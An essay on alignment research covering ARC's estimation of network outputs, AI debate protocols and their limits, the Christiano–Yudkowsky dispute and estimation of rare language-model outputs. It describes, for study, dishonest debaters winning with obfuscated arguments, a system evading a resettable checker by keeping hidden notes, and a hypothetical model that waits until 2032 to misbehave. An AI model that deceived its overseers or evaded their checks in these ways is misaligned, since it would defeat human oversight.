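In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) returned to the method from the 2022 appendix. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. They can be calculated from its moments, which are the averages of the variables and of their products. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from one.

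Cumulant propagation works from the distribution of the inputs and never runs the network on a particular input. For the random MLPs, the inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each layer first takes weighted sums, which change the cumulants according to an exact rule. It then applies the activation function to every sum, and this step usually requires an approximation because the exact result would depend on cumulants of every order. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K, drops most of the rest, and moves to the next layer. After the last layer, it reads off the mean of the output.

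A small network shows the effect of K. Neuron A receives the first input, x₁, and neuron B receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A third neuron subtracts B's output from A's and applies ReLU again. The outputs of A and B both have a mean of 0.40, so an algorithm that tracks only means calculates a difference of zero and a final output of zero. One that also tracks variances and covariances calculates that the difference has a standard deviation of 0.57, treats the difference as a bell curve, and estimates the final mean as 0.23.

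The true mean is 0.18. The bell curve fits poorly because both neurons output zero on 35% of inputs, which makes the difference exactly zero. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant of the difference lowers the estimate to 0.21. Networks with only two neurons per layer are a hard case for the method. In a wide random network, each neuron sums hundreds of small contributions, and such sums are usually close to a bell curve.

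### What the 2022 version lacked

Used as it stood, the 2022 method would not have been good enough. Take two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. After ReLU, their covariance is

0.25r + 0.080r² + 0.007r⁴ + …

In a random network of width n, two different neurons typically have a correlation r of about 1/√n, or 1/16 for n = 256. The second term is then only 2% of the first, and it shrinks further as the network gets wider, so an algorithm can safely drop it. But the same formula gives a neuron's own variance when r = 1. There, keeping only the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.34, an error of about a quarter at any width.

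Wu and colleagues made two changes to the algorithm. It now separately calculates the quantities in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as each neuron's variance. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that sums up certain cumulants of the next order. With both changes, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider. When they removed the changes, the error stopped falling with width.

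They found the changes by analysing how the error should scale, which they did because they had a standard to meet. Hilton says ARC discovered these details only because it had reoriented its research around outperforming sampling. The timing supports him. Cumulant propagation had been public for about three years when ARC took up random MLPs in 2025. Within a couple of months, Neyman reported an algorithm, an experiment in which it competed with sampling, and a sketch of a proof.

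### The result, and where it fails

Wu and colleagues prove their theorem for networks of fixed depth with random weights and bell-curve inputs. To reach a mean squared error of ε² on a network n neurons wide, a sampler needs time proportional to n²/ε², because each of its 1/ε² runs takes about n² operations. The best version of the new algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε². At a width of 1,000 neurons, this makes it about 1,000 times faster, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it to other activation functions.

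They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, checking it against the average of 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With four layers, they did 10 to 100 times better. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers, the error relative to the variance of the output is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. If so, when K is 4, going from two layers to eight multiplies this bound by 4⁴ = 256. A sampler's relative error stays the same, and each run takes only about three times as much computation. A wider network would restore the algorithm's advantage, but nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows along with width. The first full round of ARC's contest used networks of the same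 width with 32 layers.

The algorithm uses fewer operations than sampling, but it often takes longer to run because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

The algorithm does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that its average output was the probability of exceeding a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. Drawing that many samples would almost always produce no cases above the threshold. The networks were random, so the results may not carry over to trained ones.

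### Products of simple functions

Another branch of the work began before the one on MLPs. The first problem ARC tackled under the MSP was to estimate how often a random input makes every neuron in a single layer active. For two neurons that are each active half the time, the presumption of independence gives 25%, but if their inputs have a correlation of 0.1, the correct figure is 26.6%. With many neurons, the corrections interact and become hard to calculate.

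ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats this as one of a family of problems where the goal is to estimate the average of a product of many simple factors. Another is counting the solutions to a random logic puzzle. Each clause in the puzzle mentions three yes-or-no variables, and seven-eighths of all assignments satisfy it. If the clauses were independent, about (7/8)¹⁰⁰ of assignments, or 1.6 in a million, would satisfy 100 clauses. The true fraction in a particular puzzle differs because clauses share variables.

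ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, since an exact description would soon become too large. Cumulant propagation works in much the same way, but the new method adds a rule for deciding what to discard. The remaining factors are random, but ARC knows their distribution, so it can calculate which features of the product so far are likely to affect the final average, and keep those. ARC reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling on most of these problems, up to logarithmic factors.

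The exception is the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones. To calculate a permanent, one picks a number from each row so that no two come from the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible choices. In 2025, Neyman listed permanents of tables of 1s and −1s among the problems ARC had solved. ARC later noted that this version is trivial. A table with ten rows has 3,628,800 products, each 1 or −1 and uncorrelated with the others, so their average is close enough to zero that guessing zero matches a sampler. ARC switched to zeros and ones, where its method still does worse than the sampler. Having an exact standard helped reveal that the earlier success was trivial, although the standard was also loose enough to count it as a success.

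### Who built the chain

Neyman attributes ARC's faster progress in 2025 to its change of goal. Before the MSP, he writes, ARC had no particular benchmark for whether its methods were good enough. The new standard is concrete because ARC can check, by experiment or proof, whether a method competes with sampling. He also thinks the standard is philosophically justified and useful in practice.

The story of the repeated neurons is good evidence for this, but ARC also made its problems easier. In 2022 it wanted an estimator that would accept any reasonable argument about any circuit. In 2025 it studied random networks, which have no special structure to explain and so need no advice. Some of the extra speed must come from that choice. Having a standard did at least help ARC find an easier problem that was still worth solving.

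Winer believes that outsiders can speed up the work further. In his account of the Alignment Research Center's research, he calls the search for estimators extremely parallelisable. One academic could extend the MLP work to transformers, another could work on Turing machines, and a third on something from condensed matter physics.

Academics outside ARC have not yet contributed any of the main steps in this line of work. Between them, nine people wrote the 2022 paper, the statement of the MSP, the MLP paper and the post on random products, and all nine have worked at ARC. Christiano and Neyman each contributed to three of the four. The post on random products, by Hilton, Robinson and six colleagues, uses a general approach that Gabriel Wu had studied in his undergraduate thesis, but Wu had been an intern at ARC. Neyman also studied such estimates formally in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic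 Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), where he named the 2022 paper as the most closely related work and found little else.

Outsiders contributed in other ways. The UK's Alignment Project helped fund the MLP paper, and Irving was among those who commented on drafts. ARC has also published a post about work by several visitors and collaborators, though that post is not one of the four.

The most useful outside contributions came from people who were not working on ARC's problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Fischer and others had explained in 2022 how to apply cumulant propagation to MLPs, and had used means and covariances to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. A covariance formula that Wright and others published in 2024 is a special case of ARC's own. That line of research, which goes back at least to 1999, aimed to work out how uncertainty about an input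 affects a network's output. ARC could use the results because they were stated exactly, but nobody had assigned the work, and no conjecture from alignment theory had prompted it.

Winer's claim is mostly about what could happen, and there has been little time for it to happen. ARC announced the MSP only in 2025 and published the MLP paper in May 2026. The contest is the first large trial of his idea, and strangers have already combined sampling with calculations from the weights in it. Work on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, has a longer record and has involved several institutions.

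### Proofs and understanding

In the 1990s, mathematicians debated what researchers need from earlier work in order to build on it. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, compared speculative mathematics to theoretical physics, and proof to experiment. They warned that when people announce results without complete proofs, nobody can tell which parts are safe to build on, and others have little reason to fill the gaps because the credit has already been given. They wanted authors to label speculation clearly and leave much of the credit for those who prove it. One of their examples was William Thurston's theorem about the geometry of a large class of three-dimensional spaces, which they said had become a roadblock because he never published the full proof.

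Thurston (1994) replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians make progress by helping people understand mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this. Early in his career he had proved many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, and published them in the usual style. Other mathematicians soon left the field. He thought his papers had recorded the results without passing on the ways of thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping others think as he did, and many of them later proved results of their own.

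The conjecture about natural latents illustrates both views. Most readers trusted the false proof, which is the danger that Jaffe and Quinn described. The later proof in Lean is safe to build on, but without a prose version it has done little for anyone's understanding.

ARC has mostly followed Jaffe and Quinn's advice about labels. In 2025, Neyman said that ARC believed it had an algorithm for random MLPs and was still checking the proof, and the complete proof appeared with the paper. The work on random products is less secure. ARC has released its internal notes because it may not write a full paper for some time, so anyone building on them has to check the details first.

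On the larger question, ARC's record supports Thurston's view. The later work did not depend on any theorem from the 2022 paper. It drew on a method its authors considered inadequate, a distinction they could not define, and several researchers who understood both well enough to see what the method might be good for. Proof became important in the last step, where the error analysis showed how to repair the algorithm.

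Someone outside ARC doesn't share that understanding and is in the position that worried Jaffe and Quinn. An outsider can safely use the theorem about wide networks but can't tell from ARC's publications whether a new estimator would count as mechanistic.

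## Settling disputes that keep recurring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano have disagreed for years about whether developers can align powerful AI systems with methods close to those they already use. In an early version of Christiano's plan, called amplification, people would train a modest AI system, use it to help them supervise a slightly stronger one, and repeat. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained that the plan had too many "free variables". Christiano had an answer to each objection, but Yudkowsky thought each answer made some other difficulty worse. He could not see a single way to specify all the details that would make the whole plan work.

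A defender of the plan argued that the gap between the smartest aligned system available and the system in training would always be small, so people could preserve alignment one step at a time. Another participant guessed Yudkowsky would reply that even the first and dumbest aligned system needs a learning method so powerful that it might already produce dangerous goals. This dispute can recur until someone specifies how small the gap must be or at what point a learning method becomes too powerful.

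Yudkowsky, Christiano and others went over much of the same ground again in a long series of conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. In 2022 Christiano listed the points in dispute in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. After reading the list, a commenter on *Linkpost Christiano on agreement disagreement with Yudkowsky* concluded that the two agreed on more than the commenter had thought, for example that many alignment projects avoid the real difficulties.

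*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces the remaining disagreement mainly to how suddenly AI progress will come and whether existing methods can be made safe. There is also a dispute about the burden of proof. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident in claims he barely argues for. The reviewer has some sympathy with this, but answers that if a rocket's designers overlook something, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel. The reviewer also described Yudkowsky as typical of people who hope to solve alignment on paper. Yudkowsky objected that he doesn't expect paper solutions to work either, and that humanity should stop and make people more intelligent first. So even after all these exchanges, a careful reader who leaned towards Yudkowsky's side could still misunderstand his main conclusion.

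In a discussion of alignment prizes, a commenter warned of a dispute in which a researcher says "you can't prove my proposal won't work" and a judge answers that the researcher can't prove it will. The commenter thought that a narrower problem, such as getting a model to report what it knows, would help in some ways, but that people could still disagree about whether solving it is necessary to avert a catastrophe.

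### Does debate favour the honest side?

Researchers have worked on one narrower question since 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a single step that relies on a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

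The hope is that honesty has the advantage, because a liar has to defend a false claim somewhere. The 2018 paper proved a version of this. The board game Hex shows how the proof works. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether the first player can force a win on an 11 × 11 board. There are too many possible games to search, but the debaters can play one, which lasts at most 121 moves, and the judge can see who won. If both play perfectly, the winner is the debater who was right. In general, an efficient judge who watches perfect debaters can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem still holds if the judge's decisions are a black box. This matters because nobody has the code for human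 judgement, and many famous results about checking a powerful computer's answers require the exact code of the checking procedure.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but real AI systems can't play perfectly. It left open what happens when both debaters are clever but limited.

### What Barnes found

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate with people. As he told 80,000 Hours, her debaters argued about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the context. Barnes found flaws in the rules, fixed them and ran more debates, until she found a flaw she couldn't fix, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that was plausible but false if neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere,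 and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake would be able to point it out.

The experiments showed that the 2018 theorem was a poor guide to debates between limited debaters. They did not contradict the theorem, since a perfect debater would have found the mistake. Irving says the problem was "found first in empirics" and that a theoretical model of it is easy to write down afterwards.

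The standard example, which Brown-Cohen et al. credit to Barnes, uses prime numbers. Debater A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can run a fast test which shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but B can't tell which without factoring the number, and a widely used form of encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. If B guesses a range, A divides it into ten again. Reaching a single number takes about 300 rounds, and B's chance of guessing right every time is one in 10³⁰⁰.

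In this model, smarter debaters and better judges don't solve the problem, which Barnes's experiments could not have shown. The judge makes no mistakes and both debaters know that A is lying, yet B still loses. Making both debaters stronger doesn't help B, because A can choose a larger number. The model also gives researchers a definite goal, which is to find rules under which an honest debater can win without using much more computation than the liar.

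### Two new sets of rules

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the liar uses exponentially many. The rules also work for AI systems that behave randomly. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. The author of the software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This requirement stops A from hiding a factor in one of ten ranges, because A would have to write out the check for every number. It also gives up the main attraction of the original idea, that debaters could go straight to the disputed point.

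The 2025 paper restores that feature with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim rather than looking for the mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim the human judge can decide. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was.

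Suppose Alice makes the ten claims about factors. Bob can't tell which one is false, so he gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't tell either, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by one point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find.

According to the theorem, if Alice lies, Bob can keep her average earnings low with computation comparable to hers. If she tells the truth and her argument is stable, she can earn a certain minimum. An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Instability can therefore make an honest Alice lose the debate without helping a dishonest one.

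Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. Their procedure for constructing Bob needs the right answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to find. *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's list of open problems, says this is probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample. Bob's size also quadruples with each additional subclaim, growing by a factor of about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for twenty. In *When Debate Fails*, Hannah Guan and Charles Hou trained language models to play this game on long texts with checkable answers. The paper's subtitle describes the work as a study of "incentive misalignment".

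### A faulty definition, and a stronger theorem

The first version of the 2025 paper defined stability to mean that if the probability of each subclaim changed by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion changed by less than ρε, where ρ was below 1. In July 2026 a revised version reported that this definition had made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who had not worked on the first version found and fixed the problem and became co-authors. Under the new definition, errors may grow from one level of the argument to the next, but only by a limited factor, now called ρ.

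The rewards had to change as well. In the first version, the ratio between one round's reward and the next was ε(1 − ρ)/4, and in the new one it is 1/ρ. Yudkowsky had complained that Christiano could answer one objection at a time without showing that all his answers worked together. This can't happen with a theorem, because anyone who changes one part has to prove again that the whole protocol works.

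*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to pursue.

One example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him reject such an argument as too sensitive.

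In a five-level debate like the one with 66 papers, Bob has at least a (1/4)⁵ chance of catching a lie, or about one in 1,000. About 3,000 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once, whereas the full tree of subclaims has about 9.5 billion branches. In general, the number of debates he needs grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels and ρ, which is 4 here, measures how sensitive the argument is.

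Li and colleagues' result is stronger than the 2025 theorem in two ways. Bob's method works whatever Alice does, while the earlier Bob had to be designed for a particular Alice. It also works on every individual question, not just on average, which shows that the average-case analysis the 2025 paper had called probably necessary is not needed. Jonah Brown-Cohen is an author of both papers.

They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find a flawed subclaim with substantially fewer queries, even on a single question. The 2025 paper had left the question of whether stability was necessary to future work. The new result answers it for black-box protocols by showing that checking a sensitive argument always takes many queries. Substantially reducing that number would require assuming something about how people judge.

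### Changing the definition

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, described how a precise argument can also keep recurring. His *Proofs and Refutations* is a classroom discussion of Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Under the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2, so a cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student proposes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student replies that this isn't a polyhedron and offers a definition that excludes it. More odd shapes and definitions follow, and the class ends up arguing about which definition is fair.

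Lakatos called this monster-barring. He preferred going back to the proof to see where the counterexample breaks it. The proof removes one face of the solid and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its inner and outer surfaces are separate. Mathematicians can then add the condition that the solid can be flattened this way, and they learn which kind of solid the theorem is about.

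An obfuscated argument is a counterexample to the claim that the honest debater wins, and researchers responded by limiting their guarantee to stable arguments. A sceptic could call this monster-barring, which means redefining a claim to exclude its counterexamples, since the honest side is now guaranteed to win only when it doesn't need an unstable argument. In the example of the ten claims about factors, a single false claim overturns the conclusion, so under Li and colleagues' rules Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive. But the same rules would let him reject a correct mathematical proof, because every step of a proof has to hold. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest that debaters might use Lean for mathematical claims and debate for the rest.

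Stability seems to be more than an ad hoc restriction. Li and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists had already studied in work unrelated to debate. A separate group studying how to check a single untrusted AI system assumed that a few wrong answers would not change the result, which is a special case of stability. The lower bound is stronger evidence because it shows that the difficulty with sensitive arguments is not limited to one protocol.

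It is less clear how many important questions have stable arguments. AISI expects most computations in practice to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may start by interpreting a vague question, and a mistake in that step can ruin everything that follows. The 2025 theorems assume that everyone knows where these points are, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. People are now asking whether the definition of stability fits real debates, much as the students in Lakatos's classroom question their definitions.

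### What the critics contested

The only people known to have found a mistake in the 2025 theorem joined its authors. Other critics have mostly questioned the assumptions or the importance of the results rather than the proofs.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that the technical work had impressed her and that formalising the problem was a big accomplishment. But she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and she noted that Brown-Cohen and Irving had said as much. She was more excited about experiments. Irving seems to agree that the question is still open. A year after the paper appeared, he told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution to this problem".

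Another criticism is that the evidence used in a debate may not be independent. The 2025 paper suggests that debaters can make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. If all the pieces depend on one source, as with the ten safety papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagined, their agreement means little, and the protocol can't check whether they do. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by someone who doesn't work on debate, formalises this worry and says that the original authors had already raised it. The 2025 paper warns that the voting method needs independence for safety, although stability alone is needed only for usefulness.

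Guan, Kalai and colleagues object that debate assumes one of the two AI systems is truthful, although people most need oversight when they can't trust any system. Their method uses a single system, which the checker can reset to an earlier state so that it can't remember the other questions it has been asked. Their guarantee doesn't require a truthful system, but it fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset. It also covers only computations whose results stay correct when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Engineers may find this assumption about memory easier to check than one about honesty.

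Irving himself raises a problem that comes before any theorem about debate. Debate is meant to give the answer people would reach if they could work through the whole argument. If people are systematically biased, that answer may be wrong, and a perfect debate would reproduce it. The reviewer of the Christiano–Yudkowsky dispute goes further, doubting that people can judge general reasoning in small pieces. To follow a complex informal argument, readers may have to learn a new way of thinking, which the reviewer says they can't do from a fragment.

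### Disputes that a conjecture can end

The disputes that ended were about what follows from assumptions both sides accepted. Anyone who accepts that factoring is hard has to accept that the original form of recursive debate can fail when both debaters are limited. A theorem also ended the belief that only an average-case guarantee was possible, and it was co-written by someone who had held that belief. Nobody had to decide whose intuition to trust, and there is no reason for these disputes to start again.

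In her reply, Barnes accepted the theorem but still doubted that it changed much, which is close to what the commenter on prizes predicted. A proof can't establish how often real arguments are stable, or whether human judges make independent mistakes. Researchers can study some of these questions by experiment, which is how they found the obfuscation problem. A definition helps by specifying what to measure. Before 2025, people could ask whether debate would work in messy cases, but they couldn't ask how sensitive a conclusion was to errors in its subclaims and compare the answer with a known limit.

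The part of the Christiano–Yudkowsky dispute that looks easiest to write as mathematics shows the same limit. Christiano once modelled AI progress with an equation in which the speed of progress is proportional to the square of the level already reached. If the level starts at 10 and reaches 20 after five years, it reaches 40 after another two and a half and goes to infinity at year ten. The curve is smooth until then. The reviewer suggests adding a second curve of the same kind for AI systems designed to improve themselves. Actual progress would follow whichever curve is higher. If the second curve starts at 2 and goes to infinity at year six, it overtakes the first after about five and a half years, and progress suddenly becomes about eight times as fast.

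Both models are exact, and neither side has to dispute the other's calculations. The two sides disagree about whether the second curve exists and when it would cross the first. They could look for early signs of the second curve, such as AI systems that are still poor at most research but whose ability to improve themselves is growing unusually fast. But if the curves cross as late and as sharply as in this example, the deciding evidence might arrive only a few months before the outcome.

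## Testing whether a conjecture bears on frontier models

Doubts like Barnes's about the importance of a theorem are hard to assess when nobody has written down how it connects to real AI systems. It helps to write out every step between the conjecture and a claim about a deployed model, such as "this model will almost never sabotage its successor", and then ask what supports each one. The support might be a proof, an experiment, an analogy or only a hope.

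### The steps in ARC's plan

Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center describes a pipeline that runs from watching a model's training to optimising the model against an estimate of how often it will cause a catastrophe. If we start the list with the idea behind the no-coincidence conjecture, it has five steps:

1. Every surprising behaviour of a computation has a short explanation.
2. Given such explanations, an estimator can at least match sampling on trained networks, as well as on random ones.
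3. A program can find the explanations at a cost that developers would accept.
4. The method still works when the inputs come from real users instead of a bell curve.
5. Developers can use the estimates to train a safer model.

Mathematicians have usually found a reason for the patterns they discovered, which supports the claim that explanations exist. Hilton makes clear that ARC's theorem about wide networks does not extend to trained ones, because it covers random weights and Gaussian inputs.

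There is little evidence yet that a program can find the explanations. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into useful advice. He says good toy examples would be a huge win, and continued failure "a huge red flag". Cryptography gives another reason to worry, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could extract an explanation from the finished model. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training.

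ARC has only simple cases for real data. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 1, and the model squares its input. The true average output is 2. Someone with 100 inputs could average their squares, with an expected squared error of 0.06. Or they could estimate the mean from the inputs and use it to calculate the average output, which reduces the error to about 0.04. But this works because they already know that the inputs follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable formula for what people type into a chatbot.

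The last step needs a way to score the model's behaviour and an estimate that developers can reduce through training without the model learning to game it. Winer suspects ARC's tools could do this if they work at all, but ARC has not tried this.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist, but that finding them tractably is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which he defines exactly. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and produce good estimates even where sampling is hopeless, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The 10% doesn't cover the step from good estimates to a safer model. Christiano is convinced that success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of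 AI.

A plan can have odds like these even if none of its steps looks hopeless. If it has five independent steps, each with a 63% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. This is only an illustration, and Christiano did not calculate his figure this way.

The steps in ARC's plan are unlikely to be independent. If all five depended on a single fact with a 63% chance of being true, the plan would also have a 63% chance of succeeding. Christiano expects some dependence of this kind. He thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail to explain networks in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter, where messy data doesn't arise. If so, ARC could learn a lot about its overall chances from early experiments on small networks.

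By the same arithmetic, proving one of the five steps in the example raises the plan's chances from 10% to 16%. If that step had already been 95% likely and the plan's chances were still 10%, a proof would raise them only to about 10.5%, while a refutation would reduce them to zero. The no-coincidence conjecture concerns the step that Christiano already thinks very likely, so a satisfying proof should change his mind much less than a satisfying refutation would.

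Even if ARC completed its plan, the result would matter only in some futures. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, and he sees ARC's approach as a backup for that case. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years reduces the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that enough to make ARC an exceptional opportunity.

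### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the oldest experiment that bears on the move to trained networks. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a small language model would choose a particular token (a word or word fragment) as its next output. They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. The models chose each target token on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. The estimators could run the model about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always miss the token. To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs.

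Importance sampling, one of the two approaches compared, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for having searched. Suppose a token normally appears once in ten million inputs, but inputs chosen by the search produce it one time in ten. If each successful input is a million times more common in the search than it would normally be, it counts as a millionth of a success. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.000001, or one in ten million.

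The other approach follows ARC's ideas more closely. It records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, and treats the parts as independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, so 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the token.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The average losses were:

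| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Splitting the activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search that treats tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search that takes the whole input into account | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The ARC-inspired method did better than guessing but worse than both kinds of search. Its advantage over guessing fell from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, it improved at first but levelled off at a worse result than the searches achieved. They concluded that the two parts of the activations were not independent enough.

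They remained interested in methods like it for two reasons. First, estimating a probability can be easy even when searching for an input fails completely. For example, nobody can find an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Second, the last step in ARC's plan is to train the model to lower the estimate. With the importance-sampling methods that won the comparison, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. An estimate that doesn't rely on finding such inputs could give developers a new training method.

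Developers would want a method of this kind for a model that waits for the right moment to misbehave. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagined a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to write news articles from 2032 that convince it. But they could randomise the president's name and other details so that a tiny fraction of the articles would be convincing, then use an estimator to detect the danger without finding a convincing article. Wu and Hilton did not test anything like this. Their inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and their rare event was the model outputting one particular token.

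*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) complicates the ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu point out that developers would not have those probabilities in practice. They used the same models and true probabilities, but with a family of losses that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, the searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

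Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that works on the activations. It draws many activations from a fitted distribution, then repeatedly keeps those closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them. If each of six rounds keeps one activation in ten, the estimated probability is one in a million. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the 2024 activation method on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, the 2024 method did better because it tends to overestimate.

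This is encouraging for estimators that use a network's internals, but neither activation method is mechanistic by Winer's standard. Both assume that unsampled activations resemble sampled ones. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates to the failure of this assumption, since their fitted distribution was inaccurate for extreme activations. Their study gives ARC's critics less reason to cite the 2024 ranking, but it does not test the matching sampling principle.

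### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

ARC has also tried to explain trained networks that are small enough to study weight by weight. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network that the post analyses has ten parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, getting it wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The pairs of numbers fall into six regions, and within each region the network follows a simple linear rule. In four of them, the rule always gives the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers using weights that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it can be wrong only when the numbers are nearly equal. From this, ARC calculated this error rate as about one in 2π × 2,048 without running the network, whereas estimating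 it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region was already too crude, so ARC used approximate symmetries to group the regions. This roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network.

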